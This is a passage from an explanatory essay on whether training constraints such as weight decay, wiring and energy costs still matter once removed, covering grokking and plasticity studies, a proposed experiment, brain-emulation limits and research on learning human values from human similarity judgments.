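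A third set of runs applied weight decay for only 50 epochs. Applying it during the first 50 epochs raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.92 percentage points over training without weight decay. The gain was 1.39 points for epochs 25 to 75 and 0.24 points for epochs 50 to 100. Data augmentation, which crops and flips the training images at random, helped by about the same amount whenever the researchers used it, so not every method that improves generalization has to be applied early.

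After weight decay stopped, the overall size of the weights changed considerably but test accuracy did not, so the networks had not simply got stuck. Networks whose weight decay stopped at epoch 25 or 50 ended up with quite different weights from the rest. Those whose weight decay stopped at epoch 75 or later ended at different points in the same general area of weight space.

Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay steers early training into a region where many solutions generalize about equally well. Once a network is there, removing weight decay only moves it from one good solution to another. A network that starts without weight decay enters a region of worse solutions, and adding it later does not get the network out. They call the early phase a critical period, by analogy with periods in the development of humans and songbirds when a temporary deficit does permanent harm.

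The training schedule may explain part of the result. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, shrank by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 100 it was below 5% of its starting value. A network whose penalty was removed at that point could unlearn little. A schedule that cut the rate tenfold every 60 epochs gave similar results, but a test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the networks performed poorly throughout. Data augmentation also stayed on in all the weight-decay runs, so the networks never lost all their constraints at once.

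### When the earliest phase is not the decisive one

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) found a different critical period in small transformers. Each problem gave the network one of 16 symbols and two operations to apply to it in turn. Each operation rearranged the symbols in a fixed way. The network trained on 45 of the 64 possible pairs of operations and was tested on the other 19, so it could succeed on the test only by combining familiar operations in new ways.

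Training took 20,000 steps. Weight decay was four times as strong when it lasted for only a quarter of training, which kept the total amount the same:

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 400 to 5,400 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.91 |

Ali's explanation for this is that the network memorizes the training pairs quickly and learns the general rule slowly. At the start of training, weight decay shrinks both solutions as they begin to form. Once the network has memorized the pairs, weight decay weakens the memorized solution while the general rule continues to grow.

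This explanation does not fit well with the result for the first 5,000 steps, when weight decay had no benefit. Weight decay from step 400 to step 5,400 did help, and the two periods differ by only 400 steps at each end. Either weight decay in the first 400 steps did lasting harm, or the 400 steps after step 5,000 were decisive. Because the start and end of the period moved together, the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. If the later steps were decisive, removing a penalty slightly too early could lose its whole benefit.

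Late weight decay also helped much more here than in the image classifiers, although Ali's theory predicts no effect. No such window appeared when the task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Networks learned that task five times as fast with constant weight decay as with weight decay for a limited period. Because the timing varies so much, *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes detecting the critical period during training by estimating how well the network is generalizing.

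### Networks that generalize late

Some networks get every training example right long before they do well on new ones, a pattern called grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to competition between memorizing and a general rule. Weight decay favours whichever gives confident answers with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, but applying the rule to more examples does not. Above a critical number of examples, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorizing, and weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it.

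The theory predicts that generalization can reverse. Varma and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113 until the models answered every test question correctly, then continued training them on only a subset of the data. When that subset was smaller than the critical size, accuracy on the other questions fell to nearly zero. The size of the drop did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

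The penalty remained in place throughout this experiment. The proposed explanation is that the penalty itself caused the reversal, because memorizing a few examples takes smaller weights than following the rule does. A network can therefore lose what it learned under a constraint, even if the constraint remains, when its training data becomes narrower.

Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, did change the penalty after generalization. A small transformer read sequences of brackets and had to report how deeply nested each position was. It learned from only 50 sequences. Once it generalized, Xu continued training copies of it with different amounts of weight decay:

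| Weight decay after generalization | Test accuracy | Depth recovered by a linear readout ($R^2$) | Overall size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.973 | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| Halved | 0.972 | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| Unchanged | 0.982 | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| Doubled | 0.985 | 0.709 | 14.3 |

Removing weight decay after training had begun barely affected accuracy, whereas networks trained without it from the start never generalized. Removing a constraint and never imposing it therefore need separate tests.

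Removing weight decay changed how the units encoded depth more than it changed the network's accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. A weighted sum of the units' activities recovered 85% of the variation in depth with weight decay and 99% after it was removed. A small nonlinear network could recover 99% in every condition, so the information was always present, but its form depended on weight decay.

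Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Its accuracy on new digits peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while its accuracy on the training digits stayed perfect. With a little weight decay, the late drop was slight. The experiment does not test removal, because the network trained without weight decay never had it. But the weights in Xu's network grew to more than two and a half times their previous size after the penalty was removed, and with longer training its generalization might eventually have failed too.

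Researchers still disagree about how much delayed generalization depends on weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) concludes that weight decay is the main influence on whether and when it happens. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalized without weight decay while their weights kept growing, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds the same delay without weight decay in a mathematical model. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged such cases and suggested that training without weight decay also favors the general rule, but more weakly.

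The strength of the penalty also matters. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) tested networks of about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of them generalized, compared with 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1, and none at 1.0. Removing weight decay would therefore hurt networks trained at 0.1 and might help those trained at 1.0.

The effect of a penalty can also change during the delay before generalization. Lin (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different points in this delay. Early changes shifted the time of generalization in no consistent order. Later, stronger weight decay made the networks generalize sooner, and weaker weight decay made them generalize later. By then, the altered and unaltered networks were reaching solutions with almost no barrier of higher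 loss between them, which suggests that the penalty affected when they generalized more than which solution they found.

All these experiments used weight decay, but the L1 penalty is closer to the wiring cost in spatially embedded networks. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that networks trained on modular addition with L1 also generalize late, and even later when the penalty is weaker. Nobody appears to have repeated Xu's removal test with L1.

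### Learning one task after another

The image classifiers in Golatkar and colleagues' experiment had only one task, whereas animals keep learning new ones. A penalty that a network no longer needs for an old task may still help it learn a new one. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

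Loss of plasticity appeared with many architectures and training methods. A penalty on squared weights reduced it substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. The penalty therefore remained useful throughout training. Removing it after the first task would probably leave performance on that task intact and cause harm only as new tasks accumulated.

The penalty can also pull weights toward their initial random values instead of toward zero, as Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023) did in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*. Weights no longer in use then returned to a state from which they could learn again. This prevented loss of plasticity more consistently than the other methods they compared. Such a penalty would be a poor model of energy use, because it can make an unused connection stronger.

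Dohare and colleagues also found that resetting a small fraction of a network's least-used units after each example appears to preserve plasticity indefinitely. A network may therefore need something that keeps its units able to learn, but a penalty on its connections is only one way to provide it. Finding out what a brain would lose without its energy constraints would require knowing which of its other processes also preserve plasticity.

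### Modules after the pressure ends

Much less is known about whether modular wiring persists after the pressure that produced it ends. In the evolutionary model of Kashtan and colleagues, that pressure is a changing goal rather than a physical cost. When the goal stops changing, modularity decays over a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the weight given to a cost on squared connection strengths.

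In this model, the cost destroys the modules. A single connection of strength 1 costs 1, while two connections of strength 0.5 have the same effect at a cost of 0.5. Under a constant goal, evolution therefore slowly replaces separate strong connections with shared weak ones. If $\varepsilon$ also dropped to zero, the modules would stay as they were, because all perfect solutions would then be equally good.

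Kashtan and colleagues report that when simulated networks start out modular and evolve toward a constant goal, they quickly lose their modules. So many possible mutations connect one module to another that evolution almost always produces one that improves performance. Modules may therefore last longer in a network that changes only to correct its errors than in one that also changes at random.

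In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) weakened a constraint during training but did not remove it. They trained networks for 20,000 steps with a penalty on connection length, and swapped units when that shortened the wiring. They raised the penalty tenfold after 5,000 steps and returned it to its original strength for the last 5,000. The final networks were visibly modular. One that computed two unrelated formulas had split into two separate parts, each connected only to the inputs it needed.

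The modules evidently persisted through a tenfold reduction in the penalty. But the penalty never reached zero, and the researchers did not measure modularity before and after the reduction. A weak penalty may be enough to maintain modules that only a strong one can create.

### An experiment on wiring and activity costs

No published experiment seems to have removed a penalty on wiring or activity partway through training and then tracked modularity or neural codes. Existing methods would be enough to run such an experiment.

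The network could have 100 recurrent units at fixed positions in a box, with activity that cannot fall below zero. Training would penalize squared activity and the size of each weight times the length of its connection. The task would be to remember the position and colour of a cue and report one of them after a delay. The researchers would reserve a tenth of the position and colour combinations for testing. These should not include combinations of extreme values, because leaving those out of training can itself produce mixed codes.

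**Schedule.** The researchers would first train networks with both costs until accuracy stopped improving, saving copies after a tenth, a quarter and half of that time, and at the end. From each saved copy they would continue training under five conditions:

- both costs stay
- the wiring cost loses its distance factor and becomes a plain L1 penalty
- the wiring cost disappears completely
- the activity cost disappears
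- both costs disappear

The plain L1 condition is necessary because a network without a penalty on its weights can lower its activity cost just by making its weights larger. Two comparison groups would start from random weights, one with no costs and the other with costs only in the second half of training.

The learning rate should stay constant after the change, so that the network has a fair chance to lose its structure. Training should continue for at least ten times as long as the original learning, because the collapse Prakash and Martin observed came very late. Some copies of the network would continue with the same task, some would also receive small random changes to their weights, and some would learn a series of new tasks.

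The researchers would compare the networks' modularity (Q) with that of equally sparse networks that never had the costs. To assess wiring, they could use Mészáros and colleagues' measure, which places a network's wiring cost between the lowest and highest costs that rewiring could produce. They would also measure how far each unit's activity depends on a single variable, how accurately the network handles the reserved combinations, and how quickly it learns each new task. Silencing one module at a time would show whether the modules still had separate functions.

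### Scaffold, force or limit

Some constraints help a network generalize but are needed only while a good solution is forming. Weight decay worked this way in Golatkar and colleagues' image classifiers. A connection cost would have played a similar role in evolution if, as Clune and colleagues suggest, it produced the first modules.

A constraint may also have to stay in place because something else keeps pushing the network away from the solution, such as random changes, new tasks or very long training. The best example is the penalty on squared weights that slowed the loss of plasticity.

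Finally, a constraint can be a limit that only reduces performance. Weight decay at a strength of 1.0 was such a limit for the small networks that learned addition, and wiring length seems to have been one in the model of the fly's visual system.

The three roles predict different results for accuracy on the reserved combinations:

| Change to the cost | If it is a scaffold | If it is a force | If it is a limit |
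|---|---|---|---|
| Removed early | Accuracy ends low | Accuracy ends low | Accuracy ends higher |
| Removed late | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Added only late | Little or no benefit | Full benefit | Accuracy falls |
| Removed late, then restored | No change | Accuracy falls, then recovers | Accuracy rises, then falls |

A constraint can help early in training and interfere later. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) describes networks reconstructing a sparse matrix from limited measurements. Networks that had weight decay for 2,500 steps and then lost it came closer to the correct matrix than networks that kept half as much throughout, although the total amount was the same. Networks that never had it did worst. The penalty first guided training toward a sparse solution, then kept that solution from fitting exactly. A penalty also prevents an exact fit in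 the two-input unit, where, with a squared-error loss and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the length penalty holds the useful weight at 0.95 instead of 1.

Removing a constraint can change some features of a network and leave others intact. In Xu's experiment, the accuracy that weight decay had helped produce lasted after the penalty was removed, but the code changed. If a wiring cost works the same way, removing it would lower modularity (Q) while accuracy on the reserved combinations stayed level. That would mean the modules were not necessary for the network's ability to generalize.

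## Removing the brain's physical limits from an emulation

In the training experiments, a constraint was one term in a loss, and removing it meant setting one number to zero. A brain has no such number. Its limits lie in its fuel supply, in the space inside the skull, in the cells themselves and in the rules by which synapses change. An operator who wanted to free an emulation from them could do any of four things, with very different results:

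| Change | Inherited wiring | Plasticity rules | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same simulated neurons on cheap hardware | Stays | Stay | Proceeds as it would have in the brain |
| Delete simulated limits on firing or synaptic growth | Stays at first, then drifts with experience | Lose whatever depended on the limits | May become stronger or unstable |
| Add neurons and long connections | Stays at first, but has to compete with the additions | Stay, but act on a circuit they did not evolve with | Can use routes that the brain lacked |
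| Retrain or compress the emulation for its output | Can change everywhere or disappear | Give way to a training algorithm | Depends on the new network |

### The same neurons on cheap hardware

A simulation advances in small steps. At each step, the computer applies the same equations to the current state:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t)$$

Here $s_t$ contains every simulated voltage, synaptic strength and chemical concentration, $u_t$ is the input from the senses, and $F$ is the modeller's equations, including those for plasticity. $F$ does not include the computer's electricity use, so an efficient computer and an inefficient one given the same starting state, inputs and random numbers produce the same activity and memories, apart from rounding errors.

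The emulation therefore keeps limits that its hardware does not have. A simulated axon still delays its signal, although the computer could deliver it at once. Cheap hardware might let the emulation run faster than a brain, but its surroundings would have to speed up too, or speech would sound slow to it.

All this holds only for limits that the modeller wrote into $F$. The standard simplified neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, adds up its inputs, lets some of the charge leak away and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. It doesn't include an energy supply, so a modeller who builds a brain out of such neurons has already removed the energy limit, perhaps without meaning to.

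### Learning rules that depend on fuel

That omission matters because forming a memory takes energy. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* describes experiments in which researchers gave fruit flies training that produces long-term memories, then took away their food. The trained flies died about 20% sooner than untrained ones. In other experiments, flies doubled their sugar intake while forming such memories, and starving flies that had to form them had 30% shorter lives.

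In mammals, the fuel supply also affects how much a synapse can change. Neurons get some of their fuel from astrocytes, support cells that store sugar and pass it on as lactate. *Stress gates an astrocytic energy reservoir to impair synaptic plasticity* reports that stress in mice restricted the flow of glucose and lactate through networks of these cells and weakened long-term potentiation, the lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense use. Restoring the lactate restored potentiation, unless the researchers also stopped the neurons from absorbing it. Cutting fuel delivery without stress had the same effect as stress.

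*Linking Mitochondria to Synapses* reports that animals retained new memories less well after researchers disrupted lactate transport to their neurons. It also reports that creatine, which helps cells store energy, nearly doubled the number of synapses in cultured hippocampal neurons. The cultures had few astrocytes, so an intact brain may respond differently, but the result suggests that the energy supply can affect wiring as well as learning.

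A modeller who measured plasticity in well-fed, unstressed tissue and treated the result as a fixed rule would leave out the effects of hunger and stress. The emulation would then keep strengthening its synapses through periods of stress that would have weakened plasticity in the original brain. Its wiring would match the original's exactly on the first day but gradually diverge with experience.

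Some limits on learning seem to be part of the cell's machinery. Mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's ATP, take up calcium through a channel called MCU. Mice with only one working copy of the MCU gene show stronger potentiation at certain hippocampal synapses, according to *Mitochondrial Ca2+ uniporter haploinsufficiency enhances long-term potentiation at hippocampal mossy fibre synapses*. So in normal mice the channel limits potentiation. The paper suggests that this limit may save energy or protect synapses from being damaged by overexcitation. The limit may also be a side effect of having the channel, which active synapses need to keep producing ATP when glucose is scarce.

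### Limits that keep learning stable

Other limits stop synapses from growing indefinitely. If connections strengthen whenever two neurons are active together, the stronger connections cause more activity, which strengthens them further. Neurons counteract this through homeostatic scaling. A neuron that has been too active for hours or days weakens all its excitatory synapses by roughly the same proportion, and one that has been too quiet strengthens them.

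Suppose a neuron's response $y$ is the weighted sum of two inputs that always arrive together, with strengths of 1 and 0.5. Both weights start at 1, so the response starts at 1.5. After each presentation, a Hebbian rule adds $0.1\,x_i\,y$ to the weight of input $x_i$. The response grows by 12.5% each time and is more than ten times as large after 20 presentations. If the neuron also rescales both weights after each update to bring its response back to 1.5, the weights settle at 1.2 and 0.6, so the neuron has learned that one input is twice as strong as the other.

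If the scaling is deleted but the weights still have a maximum of 3, since no synapse can grow forever, the first weight reaches 3 and stops. The second keeps growing until it also reaches 3, and the neuron loses what it had learned about the difference between its inputs. An operator might delete the scaling, believing that it only holds the emulation back, and erase memories as a result.

Synaptic scaling saves energy when it weakens synapses, but stability alone is a sufficient reason for it to exist. The two purposes can be hard to separate in an experiment. When Padamsey and colleagues recorded from food-restricted mice watching films of natural scenes, the inhibitory currents had shrunk in proportion to the excitatory ones, so the mice saved energy while keeping excitation and inhibition in balance. A modeller who restored only the excitatory currents because food was no longer scarce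 would upset that balance.

### More neurons and longer connections

Adding neurons or connections to an emulated brain initially leaves every inherited connection in place, but it can still change the brain's overall structure. In Béna and Goodman's two-module network, increasing the links between the modules from a ninth of the possible ones to a third lowers modularity (Q) from 0.4 to 0.25. Extra neurons could also relieve the scarcity that made those modules specialize.

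The unchanged plasticity rules may then weaken the inherited wiring. Many synapses grow stronger if their signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. Suppose a signal takes 20 milliseconds to cross the brain by its inherited route, and the operator adds a direct connection that takes 1 millisecond. The receiving neuron begins to fire in response to the new connection, so the old signal arrives after it has fired and the inherited synapse weakens. Giving the new connection a realistic delay would reduce the problem, but would also remove much of the benefit of adding it.

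An enlarged adult brain also differs from a brain that grew large. A child's extra neurons would form connections while the rest of the brain was still developing, but an adult emulation would receive them afterwards. The training experiments suggest that the same change can have quite different effects at different stages. Nobody knows what an adult cortex would do with a large supply of unconnected neurons.

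### Retraining for output

The most drastic change is to train the emulation as if it were an ordinary artificial network. An operator might adjust all its synapses to make it better at some job, or train a smaller network to imitate it with less compute. In both cases the loss depends only on the output, so any internal structure that produces the right output will do. The emulation starts training from the person's wiring diagram but need not keep to it, and the smaller network does not start from it at all.

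Zanichelli and colleagues would call a network that only imitates the original brain's outputs a simulation. Like the language model trained on a diary, it may fail on unfamiliar questions. It also needs a way to learn after training ends. If it learns by a different rule from the original brain's, the two will diverge even if their outputs all matched at the start.

Hobbyists have already done something similar with the fruit fly. After a new connectome appeared in 2026, they posted videos of virtual fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that some hobbyists had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and others had adjusted the connectome itself by backpropagation. With that much training, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track,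 made little use of its visual input and could not play other tracks.

### Asking why evolution did not do it first

Whether it is wise to remove a limit depends on why the limit is there. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for changes to the human body that also applies here. If the change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they accept three kinds of answer:

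- **Changed tradeoffs.** The change would have been too expensive or dangerous for hunter-gatherers, but conditions are different now.
- **Value discordance.** Natural selection favours reproduction, and people want other things as well. Contraception is an obvious example.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution could not have produced the change, however useful it would have been. No animal could grow titanium bones or silicon chips.

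If none of these answers fits, the change will probably fail or do harm. Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution when nobody can say why the trait exists, though good evidence from trials can outweigh the lack of an explanation. If several incompatible explanations are plausible, one has to weigh them or find out more. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares the approach to G. K. Chesterton's rule that people who see no use for a fence across a road should not remove it until they know why it is there.

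Two of their examples are close to the case of an emulation. A drug that gave people more mental energy would pass the test, because its main drawback, a need for more food, is a minor problem now that food is no longer scarce. A drug that let people sleep less would not pass so easily. Sleep saves energy, which is unimportant when food is plentiful, but it also has other functions that scientists understand poorly and that are as necessary as before.

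#### Applying the test to energy and wiring

Giving an emulation more fuel passes for the same reason as the drug for mental energy. Bostrom and Sandberg note that the brain accounts for 60% of a newborn's metabolism, so mother and child compete for food. An emulation has no such competition. The example of the hungry mice also involves value discordance, because giving up sharp vision to keep a fat reserve may do more for an animal's reproductive success than for its wellbeing.

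Cheap hardware also passes, since evolution could not have built computer chips. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that this answer requires showing that evolution had no way to produce the trait at all, not just that it lacked one particular tool. Dense long-distance wiring does not meet that requirement, because brains already grow some long axons. The relevant answer for wiring is that the tradeoff has changed, which works only if space and fuel are the whole reason brains grow so few long axons.

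Experiments with artificial networks disagree on whether scarce wiring helps learning. Bullinaria's networks learned fastest with every connection in place, which suggests that scarcity was only a hindrance. Khona and colleagues found that sparse networks learned faster than fully connected ones, which would mean that scarcity also helped. Under Bostrom and Sandberg's rules, incompatible explanations like these call for more evidence before anyone adds many connections to an emulation.

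Bostrom and Sandberg would welcome a moderate increase in brain growth before birth or in infancy, because the size of the birth canal and the shortage of food used to prevent it. They cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, so size accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in ability. But their reasoning is about brains that grow larger, so it offers less support for adding neurons to one that has finished growing.

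The calcium channel in mitochondria limits potentiation, and whether an emulation needs that limit depends on what the limit is for. If it saves fuel, an emulation can do without it. The same is true if it protects synapses from damage, unless the modeller chose to simulate the damage. According to the paper on the channel, old mice with extra receptors for the transmitter glutamate keep their improved learning and memory, so stronger potentiation need not be harmful even in a living brain. But the limit may instead leave synapses room to strengthen when something new comes along, in which case removing it would improve early learning at the expense of later learning.

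The heuristic also doesn't test what matters most for an emulation, which is supposed to go on behaving as a particular person would. It tests for enhancements, which Bostrom and Sandberg define as changes that make some part of a person work better than normal or add a new ability. A change that makes an emulation quicker and more accurate can easily pass this test, but the added speed and accuracy can lead the emulation to conclusions that the person would not have reached.

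### An obsolete cost or an unrecorded benefit

The optimistic view is that an emulation could do without the brain's physical limits because they have already shaped the brain, and the results are stored in its wiring and in the genes. Food scarcity also shaped the brain, and many people now have enough food with no obvious harm to their thinking. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because well-fed people still have skulls of the usual size, slow axons and neurons that evolved to save energy.

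On the pessimistic view, a physical constraint may be the only thing maintaining a useful trait. Suppose a brain stays modular only because wiring uses scarce resources. Natural selection would not favor a gene that keeps the modules apart, because a brain with that gene would have no advantage over its rivals. If an emulation removed the constraint, nothing would keep the modules apart. Researchers could not tell this beforehand by looking at the modules, which would look the same whether a gene or the constraint maintained them.

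Bodies can depend in this way on hardships that few people would have expected to be good for health. Getting food used to require physical exertion, most of which machines have removed. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a sedentary life causes many health problems because the body seems to be built for activity. They also mention the theory that people who grow up without parasitic worms are more prone to allergies.

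Which view is right probably varies from one limit to another, depending largely on whether the limit is built into the cells or imposed by their surroundings. A sufficiently detailed emulation copies the calcium channel and the hungry mice's response to low leptin, because both are part of the cells. The lack of space in the skull, however, can restrict axon growth without any rule inside the neuron, because growing axons run into other cells. An emulation that copied the rules for growing new connections but left out the crowded tissue might therefore grow far more long connections than the original brain could.

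An emulation has one advantage over a body, which is that the operator can save a copy before removing a limit and restore it if something goes wrong. This protects only against changes that someone notices. A slow shift in how the emulation generalizes could go undetected by every test in the first month, and by the time someone noticed it, restoring the copy would erase everything the emulation had learned since.

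### What today's emulations can test

None of this can happen in an emulation whose synapses never change, and in most existing emulations they don't. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a minimal brain emulation needs, among other things, an accurate connectome, several compartments in each neuron, interacting chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond, and full plasticity, in which connections can form and disappear as well as change in strength. They scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model did well on all ten, and some were missing from every model. They also say their survey offers only a glimpse of plasticity.

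*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists plasticity and learning rules as perhaps the most important properties missing from a connectome. Mapping a brain at this resolution destroys it, so the map records each synapse at a single moment and cannot show how it would have changed the next day. Learning rules can also act over long periods. An animal that falls ill hours after eating a new food will avoid that food in future, and a modeller who studied synapses for only a few seconds at a time would never find the mechanism.

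Brain emulation is most advanced in the fruit fly. In September 2026, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced that an international team had mapped every neuron in a male fly's brain and nerve cord (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). The map has about 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so a simulated brain can now control a simulated body through the fly's own wiring.

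Mineault explains that such a map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. In the simplest whole-brain model, published by Shiu and colleagues in 2024, every neuron has the same properties. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. Even so, models of this type correctly predict some of the circuits that flies use for feeding and grooming.

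In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly with 139,255 neurons that walks, turns and grooms its antennae in a virtual world. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the fly cannot form memories because the model has no plasticity. Mineault writes of the whole field that "we have not uploaded flies". Flies are a favourable case for models with fixed synapses because their brains vary little between animals and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex owes more of its function to learning.

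Complete maps of mammal brains are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped densely is one cubic millimetre, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain. The largest piece mapped in humans is also about one cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their survey, human checkers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of those neurons.

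A first test of removing a limit could still use the fly, because researchers have its wiring and some measurements of how much energy its memories require. They could give the simulated mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, a plasticity rule that depends on a simulated energy supply, and adjust the rule until the model learned as real flies do when fed and when starved. Then they could remove the dependence on energy and train the model on a long series of smells. If it continued to learn like a well-fed fly, the energy limit had only restricted learning. If it began to confuse smells that a well-fed fly can tell apart, the limit had also been protecting old memories from new ones.

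## Whether human values depend on the same structure

A fly that has learned to avoid a smell paired with electric shocks will also avoid a harmless smell if it cannot tell the two apart. It dislikes shocks no more than before, but it now treats something safe as dangerous. An emulated person might change in a similar way, keeping all the original's motives and still coming to approve of different things. The argument for this has four steps:

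1. Physical constraints shape how a brain represents situations.
2. These representations determine which situations seem alike.
3. People extend their values to a new case according to the familiar cases it seems to resemble.
4. Lifting the constraints could therefore change a person's values in new cases without changing any motive.

No experiment appears to have linked a constraint on wiring or energy use to a learner's values. The existing evidence addresses individual steps, mostly the middle two.

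### When a change in the code changes what seems alike

Suppose a learner knows how good two actions are on a scale from 0 to 100. Stealing from a shopkeeper scores 10, and paying for a coffee scores 90. The learner now has to judge a third action, refusing to pay for a taxi ride. One of its neurons is at 1 if someone takes something without paying and at 0 otherwise. Another is at 1 if that person is a customer. The theft is then (1, 0), the coffee (0, 1) and the taxi ride (1, 1), so the taxi ride is at a distance of 1 from both familiar actions. Let the learner average the two known scores, giving more weight to the nearer action:

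$$\hat v = \frac{10/d_{\text{theft}} + 90/d_{\text{coffee}}}{1/d_{\text{theft}} + 1/d_{\text{coffee}}}$$

The taxi ride scores 50, exactly halfway.

If we halve the response of the neuron for customers, the taxi ride is only 0.5 away from the theft, and its score falls to 37. If we halve the other neuron's response instead, the taxi ride is 0.5 away from the coffee and scores 63. Both learners had the same lessons and apply them by the same rule, but only the first disapproves of cheating the driver.

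Mixing the two variables by rotating the code 45 degrees has no such effect, because all the distances stay the same and the taxi ride still scores 50. The energy penalties in Whittington and colleagues' theory favor some codes over others that differ only in this way. Removing those penalties might therefore change which neurons respond to what without changing a person's sense of likeness, provided that the rest of the brain compares whole patterns of activity.

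Other constraints do change distances. The hungry mice's less precise code made similar orientations harder to tell apart. The spatial loss in Margalit and colleagues' network roughly halved the dimensionality of its late layer, which could not happen if every distance had shrunk by the same proportion. But these results concern stripes and photographs, and nobody knows whether such changes extend to how people represent thefts and promises. Such changes also require altering the simulated brain itself, not just the hardware it runs on.

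### Learning human ratings from human similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a learner acquires human values more easily if it judges similarity as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or collecting a raffle prize. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and popularity. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to one another.

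The researchers then gave a simple learning program a fixed table of similarities, which came either from people or from one of 20 language models. The program could only learn how the ratings varied across the table. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received the human rating, with a little noise added, as a reward. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

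Wynn and colleagues measured how human-like each model's similarities were by correlating them with people's, which gave values from 0.06 to 0.40. Learners with more human-like similarities made better choices among the new actions. Human-likeness correlated at 0.63 with the average morality of a learner's choices and at −0.69 with the number of choices that people had rated below 50.

The similarities between familiar and new actions mattered more (0.77) than those among the familiar actions alone (0.50). This follows from the argument, since verdicts on familiar actions generalize to new ones through the similarities between them. The benefit also appeared for fairness, honesty and most of the other qualities, but not for difficulty, perhaps because an action that is hard for one person can be easy for another.

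As a control, the researchers replaced the human similarities with a table based only on the length of each description. The results on new actions were much worse:

| Similarities | Rewarded for | Average score | Choices scoring below 50, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 71 | 18 |
| Text length | Morality | 52 | 438 |
| Human | Fairness | 85 | 3 |
| Text length | Fairness | 51 | 430 |

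Almost any sensible table of similarities should beat one based on text length, so the differences between language models are more informative. Those models also differ in general language ability, which could explain why some did better. But the learners improved when Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's similarities toward the human ones and changed nothing else.

A harder problem is that people may rate two actions as similar partly because they consider both morally wrong. Their similarity ratings would then already contain some of the values that the program had to learn. Values and judgments of similarity would depend on each other, and a person's motives might help keep their sense of similarity stable.

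The experiment also used only 50 actions, all adapted from a dataset about justice, and averaged the ratings of English-speaking internet users in the United States. It kept the similarities fixed while the program learned, whereas an emulation's would change with experience. In simulations with artificial scores, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity when the researchers corrupted the similarities badly enough, which suggests that large changes could make the similarities harm learning.

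### The same preference with a different picture of the world

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. An earlier experiment, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), shows what can go wrong without shared concepts. Simulated travellers crossed mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Square blocks stood in the way, but some had notches that a traveller could walk through. Some travellers knew about the notches, and others treated every block as solid.

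One traveller preferred the pink goal but did not know about the notches. In two of three mazes, the pink goal therefore seemed out of reach, and the traveller went to the yellow one. A program that assumed travellers understood the maze inferred, with high confidence, that this traveller preferred yellow. A second program, which also inferred whether the traveller knew about the notches, correctly inferred that the traveller preferred pink.

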